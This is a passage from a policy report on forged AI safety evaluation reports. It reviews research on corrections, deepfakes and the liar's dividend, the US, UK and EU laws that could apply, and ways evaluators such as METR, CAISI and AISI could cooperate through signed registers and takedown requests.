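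Fear of planting a false belief is a fairly weak reason not to answer a forgery. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with more than 1,700 people, some of whom heard of a false claim only through its correction. A week later, their beliefs were overall no more mistaken than those of people who had never heard the claim, although the results varied between experiments. A better reason for silence is that answering takes time and gives attention to forgers who want it.

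Corrections also seem to help people who have already seen a fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed reputations, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Text-only fakes did not do the same harm. This is mildly reassuring for evaluators, whose reports are mostly text, but Dan studied personal scandals, and people might judge a forged table of test scores differently.

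A correction may not undo all the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 study that surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week. Some watched a real political speech and others a manipulated one, such as a video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the people who stormed the Capitol. The fakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realized they were fake. A video that accuses an evaluator's staff of taking bribes, like some of the NewsGuard fakes, could therefore do lasting harm even after a convincing denial, so it is worth trying to get it removed as well.

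### Genuine findings called fake

Forgeries also give people an excuse to dismiss genuine documents, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". A developer that receives a bad evaluation could call it a forgery, and a buyer who has read about forged evaluations might believe the developer.

The fake Anthropic blog post of April 2026 similarly claimed that documents from a real leak were invented. It apologized to the security researchers who had spent their weekend analyzing them, so a reader who believed the post would have dismissed the researchers' work along with the leak.

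Anthropic could have benefited from this story, because a clever prank is less embarrassing than an accidental leak. Instead, Thompson reported, it blamed a mistake in packaging the software for release. Because Anthropic was admitting a mistake, its statement is much stronger evidence than a company's claim that an embarrassing document is fake.

Someone can call a genuine report fake by mistake. The apparently machine-written page that dismissed a real AISI evaluation as fiction may have just been wrong, but AISI would still have to correct it. An evaluator can respond by publishing a short statement that the report is genuine, along with its hash and a link to the original.

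*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines cases at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might claim that AI had cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. The paper points out that such a challenge can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. A developer in a lawsuit could similarly dispute the authenticity of an evaluator's genuine report to gain time, and the evaluator would need its signing records and test logs to answer quickly.

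### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a politician, no longer active, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

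Participants then answered four questions about whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Evidence of the scandal | Politician's claim | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four studies combined | It is hard to know what is true | Silence | +0.17 |
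| Text, four studies combined | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.21 |
| Video, 2021 | Either claim | Silence | No significant effect |
| Video, 2022 | It is hard to know what is true | Silence | No significant effect |
| Video, 2022 | Opponents are to blame | Silence | +0.14 |
| Text, 2021 | It is hard to know what is true | An apology | +0.10 |
| Text, 2021 | It is hard to know what is true | A simple denial | +0.06, not significant |

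In the first study, about 44% of those who read a text story with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a claim that the story was false. The claim made even supporters of the other party somewhat more favorable to the politician.

But it isn't clear that mentioning misinformation helps much more than a plain denial, because the difference between the two was small enough to be chance. The effect on belief is also uncertain. In the last study, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35–36% of those who read that the story was false. Earlier studies, which asked a vaguer question, found no significant change. The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

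In one study, a politician's claim raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline result, and the gain seemed to disappear when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. This is only modest evidence for fact-checking, because the gain was so small.

A later German experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a large liar's dividend for video. The 182 participants watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology. The type of statement accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings that the study's other factors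 didn't explain (a partial eta squared of .22). Trust in the media didn't change.

The German and American results conflict less than they first seem to, because the studies used different comparisons. The German study compared the deepfake claim with an apology, which confirms that the politician behaved badly, whereas the American video experiments compared it with silence. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much an apology hurts the politician. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that belief in the deepfake claim explained 0.20 points of the 1.22-point total difference, or about a sixth. They suggest that the American participants may have been harder to persuade because about half the videos were somewhat familiar to them. The German sample was small, and most of the participants were students.

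Schiff and colleagues found the liar's dividend most consistently with text, and an evaluation report is mostly text. But they removed most signs of which news outlet had reported each scandal, so their results don't show whether a trusted source makes false denials less effective. An experiment could test this by telling hospital buyers that a bad evaluation result came from CAISI, then having the developer call it a forgery.

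Signing a report protects it from denial but makes the institute's unsigned reports easier to dismiss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend on a genuine unsigned recording as the chance that an unsigned recording is fake. That chance rises as an institute signs more of its genuine reports, so an institute that starts signing new reports should sign its old ones too.

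### Which laws apply

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a rule, in force since April 2024, that forbids people to pose as a government body or a business, or to falsely claim its endorsement, in a way that matters to a commercial transaction. The FTC can seek refunds for victims, as well as penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if the impersonator knew, or clearly should have known, that the conduct was illegal. The FTC's examples of prohibited conduct include lookalike web addresses such as "rnicrosoft.com".

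The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* covers impersonation of METR, a nonprofit. It defines a business as any entity that provides goods or services, including nonprofits, and doesn't require the entity to charge for them. The rule also covers impersonation of CAISI, which is a government body. AISI's position is less clear, because the definition of government mentions federal, state, local and tribal governments but not foreign ones.

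The FTC's impersonation rule would apply if a reseller used a forged METR report to sell a model to a hospital. It wouldn't apply to a forgery meant only to influence a vote on AI regulation, because the FTC excluded political and other noncommercial speech. The rule protects METR, but a nonprofit that impersonated it could escape enforcement because the FTC generally can't sue nonprofit corporations.

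The FTC enforces the rule, so METR would have to persuade it to act. By June 2026 the agency had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, according to FTC (2026). The cases it names involve consumer scams such as false tax help and debt relief. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, so one forged evaluation might not be a priority. METR could also sue under trademark law, which the rule leaves in place.

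Forgers abroad may be beyond the reach of American courts. The FTC considered making companies liable for supplying the means of impersonation, which could have covered American firms that serve foreign scammers. It dropped this provision from the 2024 rule after critics warned that it could punish innocent suppliers. In *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), the agency asked for comments on a revised version and on a ban on impersonating individuals. Such a ban would matter to independent AI researchers, whereas the rule already protects METR's employees because it covers a business's staff.

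US federal law makes it a crime to pretend to be a government employee and act in that role or use it to obtain something valuable, punishable by up to three years in prison. This would apply to someone who claimed to work for CAISI to get a restricted model, but not to someone who claimed to work for METR, which is a private body. Britain's Fraud Act is broader in this respect because it covers dishonest false statements made for gain or to cause a loss, whether the speaker claims to be from AISI or from a private company.

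**Securities fraud.** American law also forbids deceiving investors about an important fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Someone who forged a failing safety test result, bet against Anthropic's shares and published the forgery could break this law, whichever evaluator they impersonated. Prosecutors can also use other laws. The man who helped hijack the SEC's account pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving identity theft and access device fraud.

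California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it bars these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It also bars companies with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their published safety framework.

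SB 53 wouldn't apply to a reseller or a Russian propagandist who forged a METR report. But if AISI found that a model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and the developer called the finding a forgery while knowing it was real, the developer could be breaking the law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, that fine would matter less than the publicity. The California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

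The law also gives readers a way to check a claimed evaluation. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. If someone circulates a METR report on the model's ability to help make weapons and the summary mentions no outside testing, a reader should ask both METR and the developer about the discrepancy.

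The EU AI Act penalizes companies for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that sent the Commission a forged evaluation in reply to a request would risk a fine, but these provisions don't apply to an outsider who posted the same forgery on X.

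### What evaluators could share

The easiest way for evaluators to cooperate would be to keep a joint contact list. Each evaluator would provide a phone number that someone answers at night, the address where it publishes reports, and its public signing key if it has one. If a journalist called CAISI about a supposed AISI report, CAISI's staff would know whom to ask. The international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement would be a natural place to keep the list. Its members may already have one that isn't public, since they would have little reason to publish it.

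A shared public register would help the hospital's buyer more, because a buyer now has to know where to find each evaluator's own list. The register could give the title, date, hash and current status of every report. It should accept only entries signed by the issuer, because otherwise someone who broke into it could add a forgery in anyone's name.

The register's operators would have to decide which evaluators to admit. If they took anyone, a sham evaluator could advertise its listing as proof of quality, but taking only government institutes would leave out METR and Irregular. The operators could admit any evaluator whose identity they had confirmed and state on every entry that they hadn't checked the finding.

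Evaluators could also work together to get fakes removed. Two groups that fight online abuse suggested to the FTC that frequently impersonated organizations become "trusted notifiers" for the companies that register web addresses. Those companies could then act faster on reports from organizations they had already vetted. Few evaluators face enough forgeries to justify arranging this alone, but one office could handle requests for all of them. The office could also compare the fakes, as CheckFirst did for fact-checkers, and might notice when one forger made several.
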